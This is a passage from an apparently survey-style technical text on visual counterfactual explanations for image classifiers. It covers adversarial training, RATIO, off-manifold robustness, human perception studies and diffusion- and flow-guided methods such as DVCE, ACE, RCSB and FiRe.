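Adversarial training uses only pictures that belong to one of the classes. A classifier for animals and vehicles should have low confidence in every class on a picture of a classroom or a house number, but adversarial training doesn't teach it this. On pictures from outside the CIFAR10 classes, Augustin and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier averaged 56% confidence in its top class, not much lower than an ordinary classifier's 62%.

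This affects visual counterfactuals because the confidence is supposed to indicate how much evidence for the target class the search has added. If it reaches 100% before any features appear, it no longer helps a viewer judge the picture and can also stall the search.

Augustin and colleagues' method, RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution), adds a second term to the min-max problem:

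minimise over θ
the average over training pictures of [ max L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_i ]
plus λ times the average over unrelated pictures of [ max L(x + δ, uniform) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_o ]

"Uniform" means the desired confidence is the same for every class, or 0.1 each when there are ten. The loss is then the average of −log p over all the classes. It is 2.30 when every confidence is 0.1, and 4.15 when one is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01. Because of the inner search, the classifier has to keep its confidence low for each unrelated picture and every picture near it. The unrelated pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures of all kinds. The radius ε_o around them was 1, and the radius ε_i around the training pictures was 0.25 or 0.5.

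The table compares classifiers on CIFAR10. The number after each method is the radius used around the training images, and the attacks had an l_2 budget of 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average top confidence on unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial training, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
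| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% |

RATIO with a radius of 0.25 was as robust as adversarial training with a radius of 0.5, but lost only half as much accuracy. But with an attack budget of 1.0, the adversarially trained classifier did better, at 38.2% compared with 34.2%. RATIO also trains on many more pictures, which Augustin and colleagues think accounts for part of its advantage. When they used the search only around unrelated pictures and trained normally on the ten classes, the classifier still reached 52.3% under attack. Both terms train a classifier to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood, and this consistency seems to carry over from one kind of picture to the other.

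They also tested whether a classifier's confidence can separate CIFAR10 pictures from unrelated ones after a search has altered the unrelated ones, within a radius of 1, to raise that confidence as far as possible. Given a random pair of one CIFAR10 picture and one altered picture, the classifier was more confident on the CIFAR10 picture about 84% of the time with RATIO at 0.25, 57% with adversarial training at 0.5, and 2% with ordinary training.

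### What appeared as the radius grew

Features of the target class were visible by an l_2 radius of 1.0 in Augustin and colleagues' counterfactuals for CIFAR10 and SVHN house numbers. Whole shapes could appear at larger radii, and in one example RATIO was the only method that produced a realistic horse's head. Because real features can appear within a radius of 1.0, Augustin and colleagues doubt that anyone should train for robustness beyond it. A classifier trained to keep its prediction that far from the original image may learn to ignore real features of another class.

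For ordinary CIFAR10 pictures, adversarial training and RATIO produced similar features. They differed clearly when the search started from an unrelated picture and maximised confidence in the class the classifier had predicted. Adversarially trained classifiers reached very high confidence while the picture still showed no features of the class. With RATIO, confidence usually started low and rose gradually as features appeared.

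On SVHN, the second term also improved the counterfactual images. Adversarial training and RATIO, both at a radius of 0.25, gave similar accuracy under attack (63.0% and 64.8%), but the adversarially trained classifier's images had many distortions, while RATIO's showed plausible digits.

With RATIO, counterfactuals between "car" and "truck" still sometimes moved the confidence from 0 to 1 without a change that meant much to a person, and some unrelated pictures still reached a confidence of 1.0 without recognisable features. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, most failures involved "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man", where the search often added meaningless distortions. Augustin and colleagues suspect this happened because the unrelated pictures in their training data included many people, so the classifier learned to have low confidence around pictures of people while also learning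 four classes that consist of them.

### How much robustness, and against which changes

Boreiko and colleagues trained seven CIFAR10 classifiers of the same design, each against a different distance or radius, to find out what kind of adversarial training is needed. The last column gives the FID of each classifier's l_1.5 counterfactuals, averaged over test pictures and pictures outside the ten classes.

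| Trained against | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (l_2, 0.5) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2, 0.1 | 91.6% | 61.8% | 31.6 |
| l_2, 0.25 | 90.8% | 66.5% | 29.9 |
| l_2, 0.5 | 88.8% | 68.6% | 31.2 |
| l_2, 0.75 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 32.2 |
| l_2, 1.0 | 80.6% | 65.3% | 32.1 |
| l_1, 12 | 87.1% | 64.9% | 31.2 |
| l_∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 59.9% | 44.0 |

Judging by eye, Boreiko and colleagues found a radius of 0.1 too small, saw little difference between 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and noticed more artefacts at 1.0. The FID scores of the five l_2 classifiers are too close to add much. A radius of 0.25 looks like the best choice for readable counterfactuals, because a larger one reduces accuracy without an obvious benefit.

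The l_∞ classifier was clearly the worst, and results on ImageNet suggest that this is because a classifier has to resist the kind of change the search is allowed to make. An l_∞-robust network classified 18.3% of photographs correctly under l_2 attacks but only 2.8% under l_1.5 attacks, so a search with an l_1.5 budget could fool it with changes unlike those in its training. The resulting counterfactuals had an FID of 23.8. Boreiko and colleagues then trained the network for one more pass through the photographs, against both l_1 and l_∞ changes. Its accuracy under l_1.5 attacks rose to 39.4% and the FID improved to 15.1, although its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 62.4% to 57.6%.

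Even high l_2 robustness does not guarantee good l_2 counterfactuals. In a comparison of published CIFAR10 classifiers, the most robust one classified 81.7% of images correctly under l_2 attacks, but its counterfactuals had an average FID of 34.9. RATIO classified 79.9% correctly and had a better average FID of 19.1. Most of its lead came from counterfactuals that started from images outside the ten classes, and RATIO had trained on such images. A third classifier, trained only with random noise, reached 71.4% under attack, yet its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class.

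### Changes along the surface of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, treat natural images as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image space around it, like a bent sheet of paper in a room. From any photograph, some directions run along the surface toward other natural images, and the rest lead off it. Srinivas et al. propose that robust classifiers produce recognisable features because they have become insensitive to changes that lead off the surface.

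To measure this, they add random noise u to an image x and compare the effect of all the noise with the effect of u_off, the part that points off the surface. With f as the classifier's output for one class, the ratio is

ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

A low ρ means that the classifier is robust off the manifold compared with its overall robustness.

For very small noise, ρ also describes the direction of the gradient. A small change alters the output by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the squared change in output averages σ²‖g‖², where g is the gradient. For the part of the noise that points off the surface, it averages σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the corresponding part of the gradient. Dividing one by the other gives

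ρ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

A classifier is therefore insensitive to small noise off the surface if and only if its gradient runs along the surface. A search that follows such a gradient starts by moving toward other natural images.

Suppose, for instance, that the second and third pixels are 0.5 in every natural four-pixel image, so changing either one moves the image off the surface. The gradient of the four-pixel score is (2, 1, 0, −2), whose squared length is 9. The second pixel contributes 1 to this total and the third contributes 0, so ρ is 1/9. If training reduced the second weight to 0, ρ would be 0 and the search would change only the first and fourth pixels.

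Srinivas and colleagues next consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible, which computes its confidences from the true probability of each image in each class. If a collection shows cats and dogs against the same range of backgrounds, the background gives no information about the class, so this classifier's output depends only on the animal. They call the informative part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor, and prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the signal manifold, the surface formed by the signals alone.

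It is a hypothesis that this applies to real robust networks, and not an obvious one, since adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the ordinary classification loss makes sensitivity differ between directions. A classifier must respond to changes along the surface to tell real images apart, which limits how insensitive it can become there. Nothing in the training data requires it to respond to changes off the surface, so it can lose that sensitivity without increasing the classification loss.

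They tested this on CIFAR10 by training networks with several methods and increasing amounts of robustness. To estimate the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. They also compared each classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical. The results fell into three regimes:

- With weak robustness, classifiers were accurate but still sensitive to changes off the surface, and their gradients did not look meaningful.
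- With Bayes-aligned robustness, they had lost much of that sensitivity but still responded to changes along the surface. Their gradients were most similar to those of the diffusion model.
- With excessive robustness, they stopped responding to changes along the surface as well. Accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less meaningful again.

Boreiko and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They found too few features at a radius of 0.1, and more artefacts and lower accuracy at 1.0. The agreement is loose, because they judged the features by eye and did not measure sensitivity off the surface.

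Two steps of the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues are unproven hypotheses: that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. The diffusion model is only a stand-in for the unknown Bayes-optimal classifier. The equivalence between ρ and the gradient holds for tiny noise, but a counterfactual may be far from the original photograph, where the surface has curved away.

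The division into signal and distractor can also fail when there are many varied classes, because backgrounds then carry information about the class. If a spurious feature such as a watermark appears mostly in pictures of one class, it is informative and belongs to the signal, so even the best classifier for those pictures would respond to it. Although the theory gives a reason to expect readable changes from a robust classifier, those changes may also show features that do not belong to the class.

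### Whether people see another class

Machine learning researchers who know the target class may find its features more easily than other people would. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a stricter test with 119 people recruited online. Participants saw one image at a time for a fifth of a second, without the original photograph for comparison, and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

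The changes to each 224-by-224-pixel photograph had an l_2 budget of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise within a budget of 30 does not affect what people see. When the search used a robust ResNet-50 network to move away from the original category, participants chose a different category about 90% of the time at the full budget. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had hardly any effect.

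Gaziv and colleagues also steered photographs toward particular categories, as a search for a visual counterfactual does. Participants chose the target category 60% of the time when the photographs had been changed using the robust network, whereas chance would give 11%. Changes made using the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget. The rate for the robust network was still 55% on photographs from the internet and social media.

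This is good evidence that researchers are not just imagining the features they see in a robust network's images. It also weakens the case for calling such images adversarial, since people often see a different class too. But participants had to choose one of nine categories, so a vaguely bird-like shape could be enough for them to choose "bird", and two in five choices still missed the target. The budget of 30 is also much larger than the 12 that Boreiko and colleagues used for l_2 counterfactuals. With the most effective network, the probability of choosing the target did not pass 10% until the budget reached about 9. At the budgets used for explanations, people may need to see the original beside the changed image to notice the new features.

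The amount of adversarial training also mattered here. A training radius of 3 worked best, a radius of 10 required somewhat larger changes for the same effect, and a radius of 1 worked much less well. Even with the best network, disrupting people's responses took about twice the budget needed to disrupt a second robust network equally, so people and that network do not respond to exactly the same features.

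### The cost in accuracy

A method that needs a robust classifier cannot directly explain an ordinary one, and robust classifiers make more mistakes. The robust ResNet-50 in most of Boreiko and colleagues' ImageNet examples classified 57.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Someone who has deployed the ordinary network may have little use for an explanation of the robust one.

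*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Tsipras and colleagues designed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. Any classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary examples can be right on at most 19% under attack. They acknowledge that real image collections may allow a classifier that is both. They also found, using handwritten digits, that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there are few training images.

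The accuracy loss depends on the task. Augustin and colleagues' RATIO method lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, 3 on CIFAR10 and 7 on CIFAR100. Telling many similar classes apart may require the subtle patterns that robust training removes. Training with a smaller radius reduces the loss. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small changes, which keeps high accuracy and can still create images.

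The gap of 18.5 points dates from 2022 and applies to one fairly small network design, so it is a poor guide to the large classifiers and vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Adversarial training works on some vision-language models, including the robust versions of CLIP used in the newer perceptual distances, but measuring how similar two images look is a different task from classifying them.

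Even a smaller gap would not fully answer the objection. If an ordinary classifier's extra accuracy comes from patterns that people cannot see, a robust classifier's counterfactuals leave out the patterns that distinguish the two classifiers. A developer can still use the robust classifier to find a suspicious feature, add that feature to ordinary photographs and check whether the deployed classifier responds to it. Alternatively, cone projection uses a robust classifier's gradient to steer the search for an ordinary classifier's counterfactual.

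### Training on counterfactuals

Adversarial training produces readable counterfactuals as a side effect. In the counterfactual training of Altmeyer and colleagues, realistic counterfactuals are an explicit goal. For each of a sample of training examples, they pick a target class at random, search for a counterfactual x′ and select a real example x⁺ of the target class. With s as the score for that class, the classifier then learns to

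minimise ordinary loss + λ₁ [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × penalty on large scores

The term in brackets lowers the score of the counterfactual and raises that of the real example. If a search reaches the target class through an unrealistic change, that change becomes less effective the next time. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects increasingly cancel out. Each search also supplies the images for the adversarial loss.

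Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same for most data sets but fell substantially on one set of credit records. Under attack, the accuracy of conventionally trained networks sometimes fell to almost zero, while networks with counterfactual training remained much more accurate. Altmeyer and colleagues also tested the bracketed term and the adversarial loss separately. Each could improve both robustness and realism, but combining them gave the most consistent results.

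Removing unrealistic shortcuts also makes the target class harder to reach. The share of successful searches fell from 94% to 91% on average, with larger drops on two sets of personal data. The searches lengthen training, but Altmeyer and colleagues still saw improvements when they used the method only for the second half. This suggests developers could apply it to a classifier they have already trained.

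These results do not show whether counterfactual training avoids the drop in accuracy seen on ImageNet, because the networks were small and the only images were handwritten digits. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy only slightly on easy tasks, so a fair comparison would need photographs from many similar classes.

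## What happens when an image generator helps to make the counterfactual?

Someone who has to explain a classifier already in use may not be able to retrain it. Many newer methods therefore leave the classifier as it is and add an image generator that keeps the result looking like a photograph. But the generator has learned what animals look like, so a cheetah's spots in the changed photograph may be there because the classifier responds to spots or because the generator tends to draw them.

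### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Most of these methods use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps. To train one, researchers add random noise to photographs and teach a neural network to predict the noise. If x₀ is the photograph and e the noise, the noisy image at step t is

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × e

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows, so the last image is practically pure noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from noise and goes through the steps in reverse. At each step, it draws a slightly less noisy image from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the predicted noise.

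In a 2022 paper, Augustin and colleagues turned this process into DVCE, a method for making visual counterfactuals. It uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without their class labels. DVCE adds noise to the original photograph up to step 100 of 200, then removes it. This keeps the photograph's layout, but the model has to redraw much of the detail, and the classifier can influence what it draws. They also tried starting a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and found that starting halfway gave the best balance between closeness to the original, realism and visible features of the target class.

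The classifier has never seen noisy images, so its gradient on them would be unreliable. DVCE therefore estimates the clean image first, by solving the formula above for x₀:

estimate = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) × predicted noise) / √a_t

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, a_t is 0.36 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.6 = 0.63, which is much closer to 0.5 than the noisy value is. The classifier computes its confidence on the estimated image, and the gradient passes back through the network to the noisy image.

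At each step, DVCE shifts the mean m of the next image:

new mean = m + V × ‖m‖₂ × (0.1 × g − 0.15 × h)

V holds the variances that the diffusion model predicts for the pixel values. The vector g is the gradient of the target class's log-confidence, and h is the gradient of the l_1 distance between the estimate and the original photograph. Both gradients are scaled to length 1. The procedure penalizes the l_1 distance but sets no limit on it, so a user learns how much the image has changed only after it is finished.

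### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, the photograph hardly changed, and the small changes resembled adversarial noise. They therefore added a second, robust classifier, whose gradient points toward recognisable features, and limited how far it could shift the search away from the classifier they wanted to explain.

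Let v be the gradient of the explained classifier's log-confidence and w the helper's gradient. All directions within 30° of v form a cone around it. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE uses w. If w lies outside, DVCE projects it onto the edge of the cone. The edge direction nearest to w is

u = cos 30° × v/‖v‖₂ + sin 30° × n

where n has length 1 and points along the part of w that is perpendicular to v. The projection is u multiplied by the inner product of u and w, and DVCE then scales it to length 1.

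A small step along u raises the explained classifier's confidence, because a small step in any direction changes the log-confidence by its inner product with v. For a step of length s along u, the change is s × ‖v‖₂ × cos 30°, or about 87% of the increase from an equally long step along v. The confidence would also increase with any cone narrower than 90°.

The paper says that the projection always has this property, but this is true only if the two gradients are less than 120° apart. At larger angles, the inner product of u and w is negative, which reverses the direction and lowers the confidence. Such angles are probably rare, because both classifiers' gradients are for the same class. The guarantee also covers only the classifier's part of the update. The distance penalty has a larger weight and can pull the image back, and each step adds random noise.

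The four-pixel classifier's gradient points along the weights (2, 1, 0, −2). Suppose the helper responds only to the third pixel, so that its gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0), at 90° to the weights. The edge direction is then (0.58, 0.29, 0.5, −0.58). Moving the original image by 0.6 in this direction gives (0.85, 0.67, 0.8, 0.15), which the classifier assigns to the target class with a confidence of 0.51. The third pixel has no effect on the classifier's score, but the helper's gradient raises it by 0.3, which is more than the second pixel rises.

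The angle therefore sets how much the helper can contribute. Augustin and colleagues tested angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class, but at 30° and above, all of the test images showed some. They kept 30° because a wider cone would let the helper influence the search even more.

### What realism cost

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the l_1.5 budget search and with Blended Diffusion, an earlier photo-editing method that they adapted to the task. The budget search needs a robust classifier, so they used all three methods to explain the same robust network and ran DVCE without the cone. To measure FID, they divided the ImageNet classes into two sets, changed photographs from each set toward related classes in the other, and compared the results with real photographs from the target set. Returning the originals unchanged gives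 a poor score of 41.5 on this test.

| Method | Mean confidence | FID | l_2 change | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 0.932 | 17.6 | 48 | 0.35 |
| l_1.5 budget of 150 | 0.945 | 25.6 | 26 | 0.20 |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.825 | 27.9 | 108 | 0.58 |

DVCE and the budget search reached nearly the same confidence. DVCE's images looked more like real photographs, but it changed the originals almost twice as much. Its l_2 change of 48 is roughly a third of the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, and its larger perceptual distance suggests that viewers would notice the difference too. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports a similar trade-off. In its comparison, DVCE had an FID of 15.1 and an l_2 change of 38, while the budget search had an FID of 22.4 and an l_2 change of 25.

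Twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields also judged 44 sets of images, answering the same questions as the viewers in Boreiko and colleagues' study:

| Quality | DVCE | l_1.5 budget | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable changes | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

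Blended Diffusion scored highest on realism partly because it sometimes failed to change the class. When the task was to turn a siamang, a small black ape, into a gorilla, 80% of the viewers called its image realistic but only 20% saw features of a gorilla, because the image had not changed. DVCE led on meaningful features, which matter more than realism in an explanation. However, the budget search was at a disadvantage because it used a budget of 150, three times the 50 that Boreiko and colleagues had used for their measurements, and larger budgets tend to add artefacts.

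Neither the table of distances nor the study with viewers tested the cone. For ordinary classifiers, which are the main reason for using DVCE, the paper offers example images instead. These look convincing. For example, a chimpanzee becomes an orangutan or a gorilla in the same pose. The method is also slow. Six images took three minutes on one graphics processor, and five with the cone, which also requires computing the helper's gradient.

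### Limiting the change without a pixel budget

Later methods are designed to keep the result closer to the original image by controlling where the image changes and when the search stops. ACE, by Jeanneret and colleagues, starts from an adversarial attack. Before the attacked image reaches the classifier, a diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it again, using 5 of 50 steps for small pictures of faces. This filter removes faint adversarial patterns, so the attack succeeds only if it makes changes that survive the filter, such as a different mouth. The attack uses an l_1 or l_2 penalty to limit changes instead of a fixed budget.

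The filter also alters parts of the picture unrelated to the decision, such as the hair when the goal is to add a smile. ACE therefore marks the areas where the attacked image differs most from the original and runs the diffusion model again. At every step, it replaces everything outside the marked areas with the original, noised to match that step. The final picture is identical to the original outside the marked areas, and the diffusion model blends the edges.

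ACE changes the image first and then limits where the changes may remain. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* introduces RCSB, which sets the region before making any changes. In the paper's opening example, an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul, another songbird, by changing the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had moved the classifier. RCSB redraws only the chosen region, using a generator trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and the classifier steers what the generator draws. A user can paint the region by hand or name an object for another program to outline. RCSB can also choose the region automatically by dividing the photograph into small squares and keeping those with the highest feature attributions.

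For three pairs of ImageNet classes, the table gives the FID and, in brackets, the share of images that reached the target class. RCSB could change 10% of each photograph.

| Classes | ACE with l_2 | DVCE | RCSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 67.7 (81.0%) | 33.1 (57.8%) | 8.0 (94.7%) |
| Cheetah and cougar | 74.1 (95.0%) | 46.9 (99.0%) | 17.2 (100%) |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 107.3 (97.0%) | 46.6 (98.5%) | 23.0 (100%) |

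RCSB has a better FID partly because it leaves nine tenths of every photograph unchanged. In the paper's test with randomly placed regions, the FID was even lower when the regions covered 10% to 20% of the photograph, at 6.7, 9.0 and 12.4 for the three pairs. The paper attributes this mainly to the large areas that stayed unchanged.

The random regions also weaken the paper's claim that a region constraint reveals the cause of a decision, because between 88% and 97% of the images still reached the target class. If new content in almost any part of a photograph can change the decision, success in one region shows only that the new content was enough, not that the classifier had relied on that region before. In one photograph of a cat, a tiger's colouring on either the paws or the snout was enough. A viewer still learns more from this than from an image in which everything has changed.

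Limiting changes to a region allows different edits than a pixel budget does. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, repainting a tenth of the area can produce an l_2 change of up to 123, ten times the budget of 12 that Boreiko and colleagues used. But a region limit rules out a faint tint over the whole photograph, which their budget would allow.

*FiRe*, the method that stops at a confidence of 0.85, lets the edited region move during the search. It mixes the photograph with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40 and keeps the noise at this level while it repeatedly adjusts the mixture. After each adjustment, a generator predicts the clean image in one step. FiRe then finds the pixels to which the target score is most sensitive, keeps the largest connected patch and enlarges it slightly. Changes build up in the noisy mixture within one mask, which covers all the patches found so far. A second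 mask, with softened edges, covers only the current patch and determines which changes are visible in the output. Outside this second mask, the output contains the original pixels.

In the smile test, RCSB had an FID of 3.04 and ACE with l_1 had 3.21, both worse than FiRe's 1.98. RCSB and FiRe each changed an average of 1.22 unrelated facial attributes, while ACE changed 1.56. For changes of apparent age, the FIDs were 3.02, 4.92 and 5.31. The masks mattered more than early stopping. A basic version of the method without masks had an FID of 19.13 and changed 2.95 unrelated attributes; adding masks reduced these to 3.97 and 1.44.

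FiRe also needs far less computation than older diffusion methods, and produced 1,000 pictures of faces in 6.4 minutes. But both FiRe and the automatic version of RCSB search for changes only in regions where the classifier is already sensitive. If the region covers only the animal, the result can't show whether a different background would also have moved the classifier.

### Reflections and flows

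In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) choose the change in the classifier's features instead of in the image's pixels. The last layer of a typical network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the space of these features. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the photograph's features in a straight line to their reflection on the other side. If the four pixels of the worked example were such features, the reflection would be at a distance of 1, twice as far away as the boundary. The score would go from −1.5 to 1.5 and the confidence from 0.18 to 0.82. Points along the line give a series of images with rising confidence.

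A generator still has to turn each list of features into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues first rewarded theirs for staying close to the original photograph, and it learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer. A generator can therefore still produce adversarial noise if its training rewards the wrong thing. They replaced the reward with a rule that distances between pictures should keep the same proportions as distances between their features. For example, if the changed features are twice as far from a real example of the target class as from the original, the changed picture should be too. The classifier alone then determines the direction of the change, but the generator determines how the change looks.

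The newest methods replace the diffusion model with a flow model, which learns a velocity, the direction in which a noisy image has to move to become a natural one. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this velocity with the classifier's push. Where the two conflict, it splits the push into a part that opposes the velocity and a part perpendicular to it. It keeps the perpendicular part and weakens the opposing one, removing it completely when the angle between push and velocity reaches 120°. For smiles, the method had an FID of 2.18, reached the target class in 99.6% of cases and was 2.5 times as fast as the strongest method that works directly on pixels.

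*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains one flow model to change an image from any class to any other in a single run. Each training pair has an image that the classifier assigns to the first class and a similar-looking one that it assigns to the second. Another term in the training loss rewards changes that move the classifier toward the second class. The generator itself therefore stores information about the classes. If nearly all the images that the classifier labels "ship" show water, the model will learn to add water when it turns a truck into a ship, whether or not the water affects the classifier's output.

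### Does the image show the classifier or the generator?

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that methods that use an image generator explain one black box with another. When a changed scan shows a tumour, the tumour's shape may come from the classifier's decision boundary, the scans the generator was trained on, or chance in the search. The most realistic picture of a tumour may therefore not be the one that best shows a doctor what the classifier reacts to.

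The paper's own method does not use a generator. It starts with scans that the classifier labels diseased and finds, for each one, a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that label when a mask covers the rest. To change a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the method finds the most similar of these diseased scans and takes the pixel values from its set. It then moves the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan step by step toward those values, and tries a larger rectangle if the label does not change. Finally, it smooths the edges.

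On 560 brain scans, the better version of this method changed the classifier's answer in 85% of cases within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. A diffusion method also changed the answers, but it altered the scans much more. A comparison method based on a GAN, an older type of image generator, turned different scans into very similar ones, which suggests that it had learned one change that worked on the classifier for every scan. On 277 photographs of skin, the new method succeeded in 67% of cases within a distance of 0.48, and the generators did better only when allowed larger changes.

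Outside influences remain even without a generator, because the rectangle, the borrowed values and the collection of diseased scans all restrict what can appear. A person can inspect each of these, but can hardly inspect a generator's millions of parameters. A small bright patch that changes the classification from "healthy" to "diseased" may also mean as little to a doctor as adversarial noise. The paper accepts this because one of its aims is to expose such oversensitivity, but it includes no test of whether doctors find the images useful.

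Augustin and colleagues argue that everything specific to the class in a DVCE image has to come from the classifier, because the diffusion model, which makes the image look natural, was trained without class labels. The model gets no class information from labels, but it still learns which features occur together. If the target class is cheetah and the classifier responds only to spots and pushes the image toward them, the diffusion model may also add the dark lines that run down a cheetah's face, because spotted cats with that build usually have them.

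The reply is even weaker when DVCE explains an ordinary classifier, because the robust helper was trained with class labels. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* ran DVCE with the helper alone, without the classifier it was supposed to explain. The images changing a tench (a freshwater fish) into an eel and a bulbul into a goldfinch looked much the same as those made with the classifier. The paper concludes that the helper obscures what the explained classifier has learned.

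The geometry of the cone makes this result plausible. In a space with nearly 200,000 dimensions, two gradients are often almost perpendicular, and u is then 0.87 parts the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 parts the helper's. The explained classifier's gradient is the larger part, but on its own it produced hardly any visible change, so most of what a viewer sees may come from the helper's.

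Augustin and colleagues explained three ordinary classifiers with three different helpers each, and changing the helper altered the pictures no more than changing the random noise did. This shows that the choice of helper matters little, but all three helpers were trained on ImageNet and may have learned the same features for an eel. A second result is better evidence for DVCE. When they explained the robust network itself, the pictures of Granny Smith apples contained lettering, which disappeared when the same network helped to explain two ordinary classifiers. The explained classifier can evidently suppress some of the helper's features, even if it adds few visible ones of its own.

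Any picture made with the cone therefore needs a control made by running the helper alone, since a feature that appears in both versions is weak evidence about the explained classifier. A user can also restore the original pixels one area at a time and check whether the confidence changes. In the four-pixel example, returning the third pixel from 0.8 to 0.5 leaves the confidence at 0.51, which shows that the helper added that change. In a photograph, the seams around a restored area can affect the classifier, so this test works best with soft edges and large areas.

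The method in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses no helper. It takes a diffusion model that can draw a requested class and computes the direction in which this model would change the image to show more of that class. It then compares this direction with the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, and deletes the gradient wherever the angle between them is too large. The diffusion model's class information can therefore only remove parts of the classifier's signal.

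On ImageNet, the filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but the share of images that reached the target class fell from 98.4% to 83.1%, so some of the deleted signal had evidently been moving the classifier. If a classifier recognises an apple by a watermark and the diffusion model does not associate watermarks with apples, the filter may delete the evidence a developer needs to discover this. The method of Zeng and colleagues has the same risk because it weakens the classifier's push where it opposes the generator's.

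### Leaving the classifier out

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates images without a classifier, because a generator that follows a classifier's gradient also follows its errors, such as a reliance on spurious features. The method takes two collections of medical images, for example brain scans with and without tumours, and trains a network to split the generator's internal code for each scan into two parts. One part describes what the collections share, such as the anatomy, and the other describes what is found in only one collection. Swapping only the second part between scans adds a tumour to a healthy scan or removes one from a diseased scan.

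The method uses a classifier only at the end, to check the results. The classifier found a tumour in 95.3% of the scans to which the method had added one, compared with 97.7% for ACE. For removed tumours, the success rate was 91.4% for the method and 89.5% for ACE. The method's images had a lower (better) FID than ACE's, both for adding tumours (27.5 against 38.6) and for removing them (37.5 against 39.4), and each took a quarter of a second to make instead of 21 seconds. ACE changed the scans much less, with an average l_1 change of 0.003 for added tumours, against 0.021 for the method.

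These images explain how two collections of scans differ, but not why a particular classifier made its decision, because two classifiers that rely on entirely different features would receive the same images. The final check does provide some information about a classifier. If the classifier doesn't react to an added tumour, it has missed a difference that the generator captured. If it does react, the check can't establish whether it responded to the tumour or to something else that changed along with it.

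Removing the classifier does not remove bias from the data. If most of the scans with tumours came from one hospital's machine, the special part of the code could include the look of that machine's pictures, and the exchange would transfer that look along with the tumour. He and Gori acknowledge that the data alone do not determine a unique way to separate the common part from the special part, and that their method cannot discover causes.

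## How do visual counterfactuals compare with saliency maps and feature attributions?

Making a visual counterfactual takes a search of many steps, and often a robust classifier or an image generator. Saliency maps and feature attributions need none of these. They produce a heat map, in which colour or brightness marks how much each pixel or region matters to a classifier's score. "Matters" can mean several things, and a pixel that contributed a lot to the score is not always one whose change would alter the decision.

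### Four ways to make a heat map

The simplest heat map shows the gradient of a class's score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) displays such maps both with different colours for positive and negative entries and with only the entries' absolute sizes. The absolute sizes don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

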